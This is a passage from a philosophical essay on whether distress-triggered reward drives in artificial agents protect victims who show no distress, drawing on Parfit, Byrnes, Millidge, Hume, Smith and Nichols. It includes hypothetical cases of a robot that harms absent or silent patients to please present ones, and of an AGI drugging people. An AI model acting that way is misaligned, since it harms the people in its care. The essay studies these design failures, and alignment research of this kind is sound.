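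Parfit meant his puzzle about torture to apply to everyday acts too. He gives the example of a driver who saves money by not repairing the device that cleans his car's exhaust. Most people would think this wrong if all the extra pollution fell on one neighbour, but many stop thinking so when it falls on a whole city. He suggests that ordinary morality works best in small communities, because anyone who does great harm there will leave somebody with a serious complaint. A drive triggered by distress has the same limitation, since it needs at least one victim who has suffered enough from the act to show it.

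### Deaths without names

People respond very differently to someone at risk of dying depending on whether they know who that person is. The standard example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling (1968) imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an operation to live until Christmas, and expects the public to swamp the post office with coins for her. But if people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will get worse and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", he expects few to grieve or donate. Experimenters have since tested this contrast with real donations. In Lipsitch's (2016) terms, the girl's is an identified life, because the people deciding know who she is. The Massachusetts patients are statistical lives, because the decision will determine whether some of them live or die,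 but the people deciding don't know which ones.

The arithmetic is simple. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes a city of a million people in which cleaner air lowers each person's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000. Now suppose that a factory's smoke raises the risk by the same amount:

1,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 2 expected deaths

When the factory's owner decides whether to fit a filter, there is no victim to look at. Each resident faces an extra 0.0002% risk of death, and if they are all alike, all are equally likely to be one of the two people expected to die. There is a 13.5% chance that no one dies.

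Waiting doesn't make the victims much easier to find. If about 8,000 people in the city die in a normal year, chance alone will typically move the total by around 90 up or down, so two more deaths won't stand out. Plenty of people, perhaps including the owner, see the families grieve, but nothing about their grief shows that the factory caused the deaths.

Suppose instead that the risk is a rare disaster, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance that a chemical plant explodes and kills 2,000 people. The expected number of deaths is again two, but if the plant explodes, everybody will know who died and why. However, 999 times out of 1,000 there is no explosion, and an owner who skimped on the safety valve sees only the money he saved. An artificial agent that learned from distress would almost always learn that skimping was fine, and would find out otherwise only after 2,000 people had died.

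Banzhaf also describes a plan that ignored such deaths altogether. In 1950 the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, used hundreds of equations to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. The analysts gave the lives of the bomber crews no weight because they saw no way to put a number on them. The plan that scored best used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys with no bomb aboard, and accepted heavy losses. Air Force commanders were furious, partly because they wanted the newer jets. But many of them had been pilots, and they also cared about the crews, even though the deaths were still only a statistic, probably because they could imagine being in the cockpit. The formula for the simple drive likewise has no term for harm, so its optimum, like RAND's, can involve a lot of it.

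Caring more about the girl may not be a mistake. The economist Robert Frank, quoted by Econlib, describes towns that spend millions of dollars to rescue a trapped miner but won't spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save a life a year. Frank thinks this can be reasonable, because accepting a small risk on the road is very different from abandoning a known person in distress. In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) similarly asks whether prevention in medicine has a weaker claim than treatment when it averts more deaths but only by slightly reducing the risks of many healthy people. Someone could answer yes and still reject a drive triggered by distress, because it would give no weight to the person saved by the guardrail.

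### People outside the room

Some victims are identifiable and in obvious distress, but in a different place from the agent. Suppose a resident of the nursing home is crying with pain, and the robot has one dose of painkiller left, which belongs to a woman in another wing. With *w* at 2 and a detector reading of 5, the robot avoids a punishment of 10 by silencing the cry. The woman's pain that evening brings no punishment, because the robot isn't there to detect it. So the robot gives her dose to the crying resident. If her pain is the worse of the two, the drive has made things worse overall, even though the cry was real and the drive worked as its designers intended.

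Here the robot relieves one person's suffering and moves it to somebody else, whereas muffling a cry hides the suffering of one person. Anyone watching the robot would therefore think it was kind.

The problem grows if the designers also reward the robot for making people happy. A cheerful resident might want the robot to stay and talk for another half hour while someone down the corridor waits for help to reach the toilet. If the resident's smile is worth 4, the robot gains 4 by staying and loses nothing for the wait it cannot see. With leaded petrol, the drive only failed to discourage the harm, but here it encourages it, and the robot will probably stay longer next time.

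People, too, can please the person they are dealing with by harming someone who is absent. A builder can please a client with a low price by dumping the rubble in a lane ten miles away. A letting agent can please a landlord by quietly turning away families with children, and a chatbot might please a user by helping to write a spiteful reference for someone who isn't in the conversation. None of this requires disliking the people harmed, or even thinking about them.

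Harm to absent people can also be spread across many of them. Parfit describes a commuter who saves himself some time by driving to work instead of taking the bus, but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, or more than half an hour in total. If he gives a colleague a lift, the colleague's gratitude may be easier to notice than the delays.

### People who do not exist yet

The children harmed by leaded petrol were alive when it was on sale, and somebody could have tested their blood. A child who will be born in 2090 beside a leaking waste dump can't complain to the people filling it now, and no test today could find anything wrong with her. Still, if she would have been born anyway, she is a victim in the ordinary sense, because the dump will make her worse off than she would have been without it.

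A choice that leads to the deaths of future people may not be worse for any of them. In another of Parfit's cases, a community chooses an energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste over a safer one. The policy causes no harm for at least three centuries and makes people somewhat richer for the first century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. But the policy also affected who met whom and when they had children. Parfit argues that a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been a different child, and that after about three centuries, probably no one alive would have been born under the other policy. So if the community had chosen the safer policy, the people whom the radiation kills would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, the choice wasn't worse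 for any of them.

Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The woman in the other wing of the nursing home has a valid complaint that doesn't reach the robot. The people whom the radiation kills can't make the same complaint even in principle, because they can't say that the community left them worse off than they would have been. They may not want to complain, either. Parfit recalls that when a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. His early years with her had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and thought it outrageous to suggest that she should have waited.

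A detector that could somehow scan every face for the next thousand years would register the distress of the people dying at 40. A drive that added up all the readings would favour the safe policy if that policy led to less distress, whether or not the same people existed under both policies. So the non-identity problem defeats only those distress-based drives that depend on whether the act makes somebody worse off.

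But Parfit has a case that would defeat even this detector. A community uses up its resources and lives slightly better for three centuries, and then for many centuries people live much less well than they would have done if their ancestors had conserved them. In the milder version, these later people are still much better off than we are now. They have no particular reason to look unhappy, and they owe their existence to the choice. The detector might register almost nothing, although most people who consider such cases think that the loss counts against the policy. (A drive that simply added up distress would also be happiest, so to speak, with a future that had nobody in it.)

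Some philosophers hold that whatever is bad must be bad for someone, so they see no objection to using up the resources. Parfit finds this very implausible. He compares two medical programmes that would each lead to 1,000 fewer children a year being born with a certain disability. One treats women during pregnancy, so each child is healthier than that same child would have been. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, though he knows some people disagree. Adams (1989) opposes Parfit's move towards a more impersonal ethics and argues that some of the puzzles about the further future have solutions Parfit didn't consider. When Parfit introduced some unpublished work in a later talk, he spoke of undoing some of the damage he had done by writing about the problem.

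### Late, unattributed and missing signals

The easiest of these harms to deal with are those whose signal is late but clear. Asbestos, for example, causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure but seldom has any other cause, so doctors can trace it to asbestos. If somebody kept records of what an agent had done, followed up the people affected and counted the eventual finding against the original act, the agent could learn from such a signal, though too late to help anyone harmed in the meantime.

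Records are less useful when the signal can't be traced to a particular act. A complete file on one child would not have shown what lead did to her, and interviewing a bereaved family won't reveal whether smoke from the factory killed their father. The remedy in such cases is to compare large groups of people with different exposures, as Needleman did, and then divide the total harm among those who contributed to it. This also applies to the harmless torturers, because their victims' screams can't be traced to any one press of the button.

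Signs of suffering that never reach the agent are the hardest to replace, except in the case of the woman in the other wing. She can speak for herself, so a nurse with a telephone might be enough. But nobody can contact the victims of an explosion that hasn't happened, or people who will be born in three hundred years. Somebody has to estimate the harm before there is any victim to examine, and give the agent a reason to avoid it that doesn't depend on hearing from anyone. In the non-identity cases, whoever does this must also decide whether an outcome can be bad when it is worse for no one.

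## The view that learning extends the drive to harms without signals

Most people would refuse to break the finger of a man under anaesthetic, even though he would lie still. They have seen injured people in pain, and the thought of causing an injury is now unpleasant in itself. If an artificial agent could acquire the same aversion, it might need to see and hear distress only while learning.

### From the cry to the act

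Blair's theory has included this step from the start. Blair and colleagues describe how, once conditioning has made the thought of a harmful act unpleasant, that thought can trigger the reaction even when no victim is in sight. In *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality*, Blair (2017) argues that moral development also depends on learning which of one's own actions bring good or bad results.

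Children's moral judgements fit this account. From about age three, they tend to think that talking in class would be fine if no rule forbade it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Blair and colleagues explain that lifting the rule removes the teacher's expected anger but not the victim's expected distress. Children with autism draw the same distinction, even though they often find it hard to work out what other people think. So a child can apparently learn that hitting is bad without picturing the victim's thoughts. This suggests the aversion could also protect someone whose mind is hard to read.

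The learned response can also attach to the act itself, whatever its results. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* cites evidence that people find simulated acts of harm unpleasant even when nothing bad comes of them. According to *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, storing a fixed value for an action is more efficient but less flexible, a trade-off that may be worthwhile for acts that are almost always prohibited.

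An aversion of this kind is robust, but it tracks harm only roughly. Firing a fake gun at an actor can feel bad even though it hurts nobody. Pumping leaded petrol didn't feel bad, because no cry ever followed it, yet it hurt a great many people. Learning can easily extend the aversion from pulling hair to pinching, since both involve hurting somebody at close range, but extending it to exhaust fumes is much harder.

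Understanding that something is being harmed might extend the drive to some harms without signals. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme that will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the harm. Most (85%) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Blair and colleagues suggest that people attach an unpleasant expectation to the harmed environment, and that this affects how they judge the chairman's intentions. Researchers dispute this explanation, but if it is right, the learned aversion can extend to harming something that has no face to show distress.

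The extended drive still depends on recognising the harm. Blair and colleagues also point out that people treat a forbidden act as only a breach of convention if they believe it has no victim. A driver in 1968 who hadn't heard about the dangers of lead had no reason to think that filling his tank with leaded petrol harmed anyone.

### Visible spiders and hidden ones

Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how a drive could respond to things the senses don't detect. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that people can get a reward just by thinking. For example, someone who puzzles over a remark for an hour and then realises it was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing new has happened.

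His simplest example is a spider. Evolution could build a rough detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one that somebody only has reason to believe is nearby, since there is nothing to see. The only link between the two cases is that people think about them in similar ways.

Suppose a person learns to fear visible spiders and the fear then spreads to hidden ones. If it spreads only downstream of the reward signal, in what the person has learned from past punishments, the fear of hidden spiders will eventually disappear, because a hidden spider triggers no punishment and the learning algorithm picks up the difference. The person could see a spider, close his eyes and feel better. But if the fear also spreads upstream of the reward signal, the belief that a spider is nearby itself produces a real punishment, which keeps reinforcing the fear of hidden spiders.

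*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), also by Byrnes, attributes this to what he calls short-term predictors. A short-term predictor takes in the person's current understanding of a situation and learns to guess how the innate circuits are about to react. The guess can then set off the reaction by itself. Byrnes doesn't write this as an equation, but in the simple drive described earlier, it would mean replacing the detector's reading *D*(*x*) with a prediction:

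*r* = −*w* × *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is what the agent currently has in mind, and *P*(*m*) is the predictor's estimate of distress. Suppose the nursing home robot has learned from patients who cry out, and its predictor now outputs 5 whenever the robot knows it is wrenching a shoulder. With the silent man, *D*(*x*) is still 0, but *P*(*m*) is 5. Finishing the lift is therefore worth 3 − (2 × 5) = −7, and the robot stops.

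### Detecting a person and guessing what they feel

The human circuit that Byrnes proposes starts with innate detectors for the presence of another human, not for distress. They respond to signs such as a face, a voice, a touch or a way of walking, and they switch on what he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A short-term predictor also lets the flag come on when someone is only thinking about another person, such as a friend in another country.

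The feeling comes from the observer's own model of that person. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, the observer stops attending to signals from his own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling active in his mind at that moment is therefore likely to be one he associates with the other person. Predictors trained on his own pain or stress then pass the feeling on to the innate circuits. In Byrnes's example, one predictor learns that talking to Zoe, a tyrannical boss, is stressful for her employee, while another responds when Zoe herself seems stressed.

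If the observer regards the other person as a friend, thinking that she feels good is rewarding and thinking that she feels bad is punishing. Byrnes calls both responses Sympathy Reward. They can occur when the friend is far away, because a letter saying that she is ill changes what the observer believes she feels. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward also helps explain why people find general principles appealing, such as the principle that we should prevent the suffering of any sentient being. This is the most ambitious version of the view that learning extends the drive to harms without signals, since the drive would help people endorse rules that cover victims they will never meet.

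Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he calls the circuit that uses them to produce compassion speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the brain the flag might be.

If he is right, the drive misses different victims than a simple distress detector would. A stoic man with a broken rib has a human face, and an observer who knows about the rib can work out that it hurts. But a fish has no human-like face, voice or gait, so seeing it guard a wound may never switch the flag on. An estimate of two expected deaths may not either, unless the reader pictures somebody dying. A child who has lost a few IQ points to lead may switch it on but evoke no sympathy for her loss, because she doesn't feel bad about it.

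Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to fire:

- The observer isn't thinking about the other person, as when a driver fills his tank without a thought for the children who will breathe the fumes.
- He is thinking about her, but not as a person. He may be attending to a deformity instead of her face, or seeing her as a kind of automaton.
- He sees her as an enemy, in which case her suffering starts to seem good.
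- He sees her as unimportant. In Byrnes's circuit, the observer's arousal on noticing someone multiplies the sympathy, so a person who seems not to matter gets less of it.
- He thinks she is doing well when she isn't, as a nurse might with the smiling patient who rates her pain at 8.

People can also bring these failures on themselves, for example by looking away.

### Whether an unconfirmed response fades

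The most obvious objection to the view that learning will extend the drive to harms without signals is that a learned response usually weakens when the event it anticipates stops occurring, which psychologists call extinction. If an agent learned to dislike wrenching shoulders because people cried out, it should lose that dislike with patients who never cry out.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard equation for conditioning from 1972, gives an idea of how fast this might happen:

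Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − *V*)

*V* is the strength of the learned response, and Δ*V* is its change in one trial. *λ* is the strength that the outcome supports, which is 1 if a cry follows and 0 if none does. *αβ* is the combined learning rate, which depends on how noticeable the act and the cry are. If *αβ* is 0.1 and no cry follows, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining strength. A response that starts at 1 falls to 0.9 after one trial, 0.48 after seven and 0.098 after 22.

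The robot would start hurting people well before then. When *V* is at full strength, the robot expects a punishment of 10 for wrenching a shoulder and a reward of 3 for finishing the lift. After 12 unconfirmed trials, *V* is below 0.3, so the expected punishment is smaller than the reward and the robot does better to carry on.

Most homes would have some patients who cry out and some who don't. If half of them cry out and the robot can't tell them apart, *V* stays near 0.5. The expected punishment is then about 5, which is still enough to stop the robot. A robot that can tell them apart is more dangerous. When several things are present at once, the *V* in the brackets is their combined strength. After enough trials with both kinds of patient, wrenching a shoulder has a strength of 1 and a motionless face has a strength of −1, so together they predict no punishment, and the motionless face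 has become a sign of safety. Under the rule, it would also cancel the robot's aversion to other harms, such as dropping a patient, even if the robot had never dropped a silent patient before.

Extinction needs trials, though, and an agent that avoids an act doesn't get any. *Victimization experiences and the stabilization of victim sensitivity* describes early experiments in which animals learned to move when a tone warned them of an electric shock. On the usual explanation, the tone frightened them, moving relieved the fear, and the relief rewarded moving. An animal that always moves in time never finds out whether the shock would still have come. Similarly, a robot that never wrenched anyone's shoulder would never learn that it could do so without seeing signs of distress.

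This protects the silent man only if the robot can and does avoid hurting him. It may hurt him by accident, or because staff have told it to finish the lift. The surgeons who operated on newborns with little anaesthetic had good reasons to operate. A surgeon who operated on 22 babies too paralysed to cry would have had 22 trials in which no cry confirmed that the surgery hurt.

Upstream generalisation is another possible reply. If the predictor produces a real punishment whenever the robot recognises that it is wrenching a shoulder, that punishment confirms the aversion even if nobody cries out. But the predictor itself has to learn from something. If it learns from the distress detector, and updates each time the detector stays at zero, its own reading will fall in the same way, so the objection now applies to the predictor.

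Byrnes answers that a predictor doesn't update every time the brain consults it. He gives the example of someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. If the brain learned from whatever they had in mind, they would come to find Taylor Swift alarming. Instead, the spider grabs their attention, and they learn from what they now see. When they later imagine or remember a spider, the brain consults the predictor, but the predictor's learning rate is zero. (For the brain's more general models of the world, Byrnes says the rate is zero or almost zero.) The person can therefore think about a hidden spider many times without the fear wearing off.

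Byrnes doesn't apply this to victims who show no distress, but it seems to follow that an agent could keep responding to absent victims while it stops responding to calm victims in plain view. When the robot thinks about the woman in the other wing who needs her painkiller, it consults the predictor and observes nothing that would correct the prediction. When it lifts the silent man, it is watching him, and each quiet lift counts as evidence that wrenching his shoulder is harmless. Being nearby could therefore make things worse for a victim who can't express pain, whereas with a simple distress detector, nearby victims at least had a chance of being noticed.

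In Byrnes's full circuit, this would happen by a different route. The predictors that supply feelings learn only while the observer is attending to his own body, so watching a calm patient wouldn't change them, but it could change what he believes about the patient. After enough lifts without visible distress, he may conclude that the man doesn't mind. If he knows that a stroke has paralysed the man's face, he has good reason to resist that conclusion, so medical knowledge may protect the patient as much as sympathy does.

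Absent victims also affect a person's motivation only while that person is thinking about them. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes asks why anyone attends to a suffering friend when doing so is unpleasant. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, the reward from thinking that other people think well of you, which makes it pleasant to imagine being an obviously compassionate person. This reward might lead people to think about distant victims their friends care about, but it would do little for victims nobody mentions.

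### Whether empathy comes by default

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that evolution didn't need to build a special circuit to make people care about each other. No animal can experience every possible situation, so its brain has to learn a reward model, which estimates how good or bad an unfamiliar situation would be. A brain that represents the world efficiently will use much the same concepts for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", because separate sets would take at least twice as much storage. A reward model trained on the animal's own pain may then rate another animal's pain as bad too, and Millidge thinks empathy grows out of this mistake. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* makes a related argument, that people model other people's emotions with circuits that also register their own.

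On Millidge's account, an agent would respond to its own idea of the victim's state, even if the victim showed no distress. That would help the paralysed patient. But he also predicts that empathy will be stronger the more the victim resembles the agent, and he notes that people empathise less with species more distantly related to us. Fish and insects would again receive little empathy. Humans might too, if the agent is an AGI that runs in a data centre and has no body like ours, though Millidge hopes that training on human writing would bring its concepts closer to our experience.

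Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may look forward to her first piece of feta, but she forms a separate opinion of feta once she has tasted it. Similarly, eating tofu leaves a person full, whereas watching a friend eat it leaves them hungry. A reward model that keeps learning will soon rate eating and watching differently. Byrnes thinks that any concern for others arising from the similarity between them would soon disappear.

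This is the extinction objection applied to empathy. Byrnes accepts that the concepts continue to overlap, that evolution may have used the overlap to build real social instincts, and that something might stop the reward model from correcting its mistake. But he asks what that something is, because it would be a specific evolved mechanism, and Millidge's basic claim is that empathy arises without one.

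Experiments on animals don't settle whether learning extends the drive to harms without signals. Millidge cites rats that go without food if pulling a lever for it would give another rat a painful shock. Byrnes cites other rats that choose whichever arm of a maze benefits a companion, or free a companion from a restraint, but he points out that they may simply find a happy squeak rewarding. The rats in the lever experiment may likewise have been avoiding a squeal, in which case they were responding to a signal.

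Byrnes has the better argument, at least for an agent that keeps learning and can distinguish itself from others. Designers who relied on Millidge's mechanism to protect victims who show no distress would be depending on an error that further training tends to remove.

### What Byrnes would build into an AGI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers which of these drives to give a brain-like AGI. He would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering.

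One of his worries is the size of the AGI's moral circle, the set of beings it cares about. If the circle is too small, the AGI might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria. If it is too large, the AGI might use resources for the welfare of teddy bears instead of people. In humans, the innate detectors reliably lead to concern for family members and reliably don't for bacteria. For beings in between, culture and motivation matter a lot. Somebody who sees bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because his friends do.

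The designers of an AGI could choose its detectors, since software can already recognise human faces and speech. People's own detectors also seem to respond to charismatic animals. On a gut feeling, Byrnes leans towards tuning the AGI to care about people and not animals, and having it treat animals well as far as people want it to. He adds that people mostly do want animals treated well "when it's costless". That qualification is large, because treating animals well often costs money, and fish and insects are among the animals whose suffering people are least likely to notice. An AGI tuned this way could become much better than people at recognising pain in a fish and still have no reason of its own to prevent it.

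Harms that feel good pose another problem. Byrnes thinks a very powerful AGI with nothing but Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. The people on the tables would show no distress, and even an AGI that knew exactly how they felt would find nothing to correct. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI take pride in respecting what people want.

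The AGI would also need a way to connect its reward to its concepts of human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch many humans, for example on YouTube, and then having programmers find and label its concepts of emotions. With a suitable label, the drive could respond to the AGI's belief that somebody is in pain, so it would cover a paralysed patient as long as the AGI understood his condition.

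But this approach faces what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose an AGI learns its basic reactions from cases labelled as good or bad. If it keeps updating on new labelled cases, it will eventually meet situations, perhaps created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. Byrnes sees this as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. If the AGI stops updating, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions will no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He leans towards continuing to update, noting that people already live this way, and hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

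If the robot keeps updating, the extinction problem can return for victims who show no distress. If its labels come from visible distress, it records every painful lift of the silent man as harmless. If it stopped updating, it would keep its aversion to wrenching shoulders, but perhaps only until it learned to think about its work in new terms, such as loads on joints, that the old aversion wasn't attached to. Continuing to update looks much safer if some labels come from another source, such as an X-ray of the man's shoulder.

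## The view that concern answers to a person's situation, not their expression

An X-ray of the silent man's shoulder shows what happened to him, regardless of his expression. According to a theory much older than Blair's, people respond mostly to what has happened to someone. On this view, a cry matters because it suggests that something bad has happened, and an onlooker who already knows what happened doesn't need the cry.

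### Hume's sleeping victims

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of compassion*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), describes people who pity a man more because he doesn't complain, and more still if he is so patient that his misfortune doesn't trouble him at all. Hume thinks a murder is worse if the victims were asleep and felt perfectly safe. He adds that, according to historians, an infant prince held captive by his enemies deserves more compassion the less he understands of his condition.

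Hume's patient man resembles a stoic in hospital, his murdered sleepers resemble someone assaulted under anaesthetic, and his prince resembles a victim who never learns of the harm. A distress detector would register nothing in any of these cases, but Hume reports that people feel more concern for these victims than they would if the victims were upset.

His explanation is that experience teaches people how much sorrow a misfortune usually brings. When they see the misfortune, they imagine that sorrow so vividly that they begin to feel it, even when the man in front of them is an exception to the general rule. People blush for a fool who feels no shame for the same reason. The contrast between the victim's calm and his real situation then makes the feeling stronger.

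Later in the *Treatise*, Hume imagines seeing a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses. He would run to help at once, although the man is neither hurt nor afraid. So sympathy can respond to a pain that doesn't exist yet. But this stranger is in full view, and the horses are close. Hume says we can't extend sympathy into the future unless something striking in the present prompts it, just as pipes can't carry more water than rises at the fountain. We have no such prompt to sympathize with a child who will be born beside a leaking waste dump in 2090.

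Hume acknowledges that pity depends "in a great measure, on the contiguity, and even sight of the ...". He also thinks weak sympathy can be worse than none, since ordinary poverty tends to make people contemptuous and only great misery, or misery vividly described, makes them kind. If the suffering is too vivid, kindness disappears again, and a person who watches torture on the rack feels little except horror. The simple drive has no such reversals, because its punishment rises steadily with the detector's reading. Designers who copied sympathy as Hume describes it might also copy the contempt for ordinary poverty.

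### Smith's change of places

Adam Smith argues in *Of Sympathy*, the first chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), that sympathy comes less from seeing someone's emotion than from seeing the situation that caused it. He accepts that a smile cheers people up and a sad face makes them sad. But when someone wails and nobody knows why, he says, onlookers feel more uneasy and curious than sorry until they learn what happened.

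Anger is a better example for Smith, because one person shows the emotion and another gets the sympathy. Strangers tend to turn against a furious man. They don't know what provoked him, but they can see that whoever he is angry with may be in danger, and they take that person's side, even if that person is in another town. A detector that scored each face separately would miss the person in danger, since the only face in view belongs to the man who may do the harm.

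Smith thinks onlookers do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. He tries the idea on people who don't feel what the onlooker feels:

- A man who has lost his reason laughs and sings. Onlookers pity him more than almost anyone, although he feels no misery. Here the cue is worse than missing, because it points the wrong way. A robot with a reward for smiles would count him as one of its successes.
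- A sick infant moans but can't say what it feels. Its mother adds her own sense of its helplessness and her fear of what the illness will do next. The infant has no such fear, so part of her sorrow is about a harm still to come.
- The dead feel nothing. People pity them anyway for losing the sunlight and their friends' company, and for lying in a cold grave while everyone forgets them. This is the extreme case of a victim with no distress to find, now or later.

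Hume and Smith both discuss the fool who feels no shame, but they disagree about why people blush for him. Hume thinks the onlooker has learned what people usually feel in such a situation, while Smith thinks the onlooker imagines how ashamed he would be in the fool's place. The difference matters a good deal for anyone who wants to build the drive into a machine.

### Hoffman's routes to empathy

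The psychologist Martin Hoffman developed a modern account of how children come to feel empathy, most fully in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000). He describes five ways in which another person's trouble can arouse it:

1. Mimicry. The observer copies the victim's expression and picks up the feeling from his own face and posture.
2. Conditioning. The observer has often been distressed at the same time as somebody else, so signs of distress in others now upset him.
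3. Direct association. Something about the victim or the situation, such as blood, reminds the observer of a painful experience of his own.
4. Association through language. A letter or a news report describes what happened, and the words call up the feeling.
5. Role-taking. The observer imagines being in the victim's position, or imagines how the victim feels.

Mimicry needs an expression to copy, but a letter or an act of imagination can arouse concern without one. The routes that depend on expression develop first. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014) report in *The emergence of human prosociality* that newborns cry when they hear another baby in distress, but not when they hear equally loud sounds or recordings of their own crying. As children get better at working out what other people think and feel, they also become better able to help when the victim is absent.

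Hoffman thought that older children can also feel empathy for another person's life condition. Once a child understands that other people's lives continue beyond the present moment, she can feel sorry for a seriously ill classmate even while he is laughing at a joke. She can also feel for a whole group, such as the poor. Of these writers, Hoffman comes closest to covering slow and widespread harms.

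But Hoffman admitted that empathy is biased. People feel more of it for family, friends and others like themselves, and more for a victim who is present than for one who is absent or will suffer in the future. He hoped that moral principles would partly correct this. Hume had admitted much the same about sight and distance, so two of the main authorities for the situation view agree that such concern works best at close range in practice.

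### Why people don't simply walk away

In *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, Shaun Nichols, who raised the earthquake objection to Blair, gives a more direct argument against relying on cues alone. On the simplest account, he says, a cry is like bad music. If people helped only to stop an unpleasant noise, they could just as well leave the room.

People often stay to help when they could leave. In a 1974 experiment that Nichols describes, participants passed a room in which a man gave a sharp cry, apparently from an electric shock, and then pretended to be unconscious. He was already quiet, so helping him would not stop any cries. Everyone offered help when he was no longer touching the equipment, and more than 90% did when he was still touching it and they might have got a shock too.

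The psychologist Daniel Batson tested the point more carefully. His participants watched what they thought was live video of a woman receiving electric shocks during a series of trials. Some had to watch only the first two trials, while others had to watch them all. Batson's team then offered to let them take her place in some of the trials. Participants led to feel little empathy were much less likely to help if they could leave early. Those led to feel more empathy were equally likely to help either way. Nichols infers that the belief that the woman is in pain must sustain the motive to help, because leaving removes the sight of her but not that belief.

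He therefore thinks that altruistic motivation requires the ability to attribute distress to someone else. He calls the system that turns such a belief into concern the Concern Mechanism. Unlike Smith, he doesn't think people have to imagine themselves in the victim's place. Children begin to comfort others in their second year, well before they can reliably recognize that someone else has a false belief. In another experiment, a parent pretended to hit a finger with a hammer. Few of the children comforted the parent, but the autistic children did so as often as the others. Autistic children usually find it hard to take another person's perspective.

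A defender of the cue account could reply that walking out doesn't erase the memory of the woman's face. On Blair's theory, a thought can become unpleasant through conditioning, so the memory might keep the motive going without any belief about her feelings. Batson's participants had all seen her discomfort, and the passers-by had all heard the man cry out. These experiments therefore show that concern can outlast a cue, but not that it can start without one, as it would have to for the silent man in the nursing home.

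Nichols also discusses a case with no cue of distress, from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Wendy's husband is secretly unfaithful. Walter finds out and feels sorry for her, though she feels fine. Sober and Wilson conclude that people can be moved by someone's objective situation without thinking about that person's state of mind. Nichols replies that Walter may be imagining how Wendy would feel if she knew, and that there is no evidence he can see that anyone sympathises without some grasp of other minds. That seems a fair reply, but it goes beyond his own minimal account, in which concern needs only the belief that someone is in distress. Walter knows that Wendy isn't in distress, so on that account he has no reason to feel concern.

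### Accidents and Blair's reply

Nichols's objection about natural disasters also applies to smaller cases. Somebody who trips over a rock may yelp, and a recording of an actor crying may be horrible to listen to, but nobody thinks a wrong has taken place. Nichols argues that an observer can only tell these cases from an assault by knowing whether anyone is really in distress and whether someone caused it on purpose, both of which require some understanding of minds.

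Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, proposes that moral judgement combines information about which acts are forbidden with an emotional response. If so, a rule backed by an emotion other than concern might also seem more than a convention. In an experiment he reports, people treated disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, much as they treat moral offences. The feeling behind a rule may therefore not have to come from anyone's suffering. This is mildly encouraging for victims who show no suffering, though disgust would be a strange basis for protecting them.

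Blair and colleagues accept that intentions matter and that many kinds of moral reasoning require people to represent others' mental states, but they think people can find harmful acts aversive without doing so. They cite a story in which someone in a park hears a stranger's baby cry and looks inside its nappy in case it is hurt. Most people find this deeply inappropriate because they imagine what the baby's carer would think on coming back. Autistic people often have trouble seeing the problem. So the cry may be enough to prompt concern without showing what response would be acceptable.

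Blair's main evidence is that autistic children's moral judgement seems unrelated to how well they do on false-belief tests. Nichols answers that these tests are demanding, and that autistic children can attribute simple wants and feelings to other people, so they may be attributing distress as well. To settle the matter, researchers would need to find people who react to signs of distress but have no concept of distress, and autistic children don't fit that description.

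For victims who show no distress, what each side adds to the cue matters more than which side is right. Knowing about intentions helps an observer exclude harms nobody intended, such as earthquakes, but doesn't help them notice that the silent man is hurt. Believing that he is in distress does help, if the observer has a reason to believe it other than visible signs.

### What the drive would take as input

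A drive on this model would take as its input an estimate of the victim's state, worked out from the situation:

*r* = −*w* × *E*(*s*)

Here *s* is what the agent believes has happened, is happening or is about to happen to someone, and *E*(*s*) is the agent's estimate of how bad that is for the person. The agent may use the person's facial expression as evidence, but doesn't have to.

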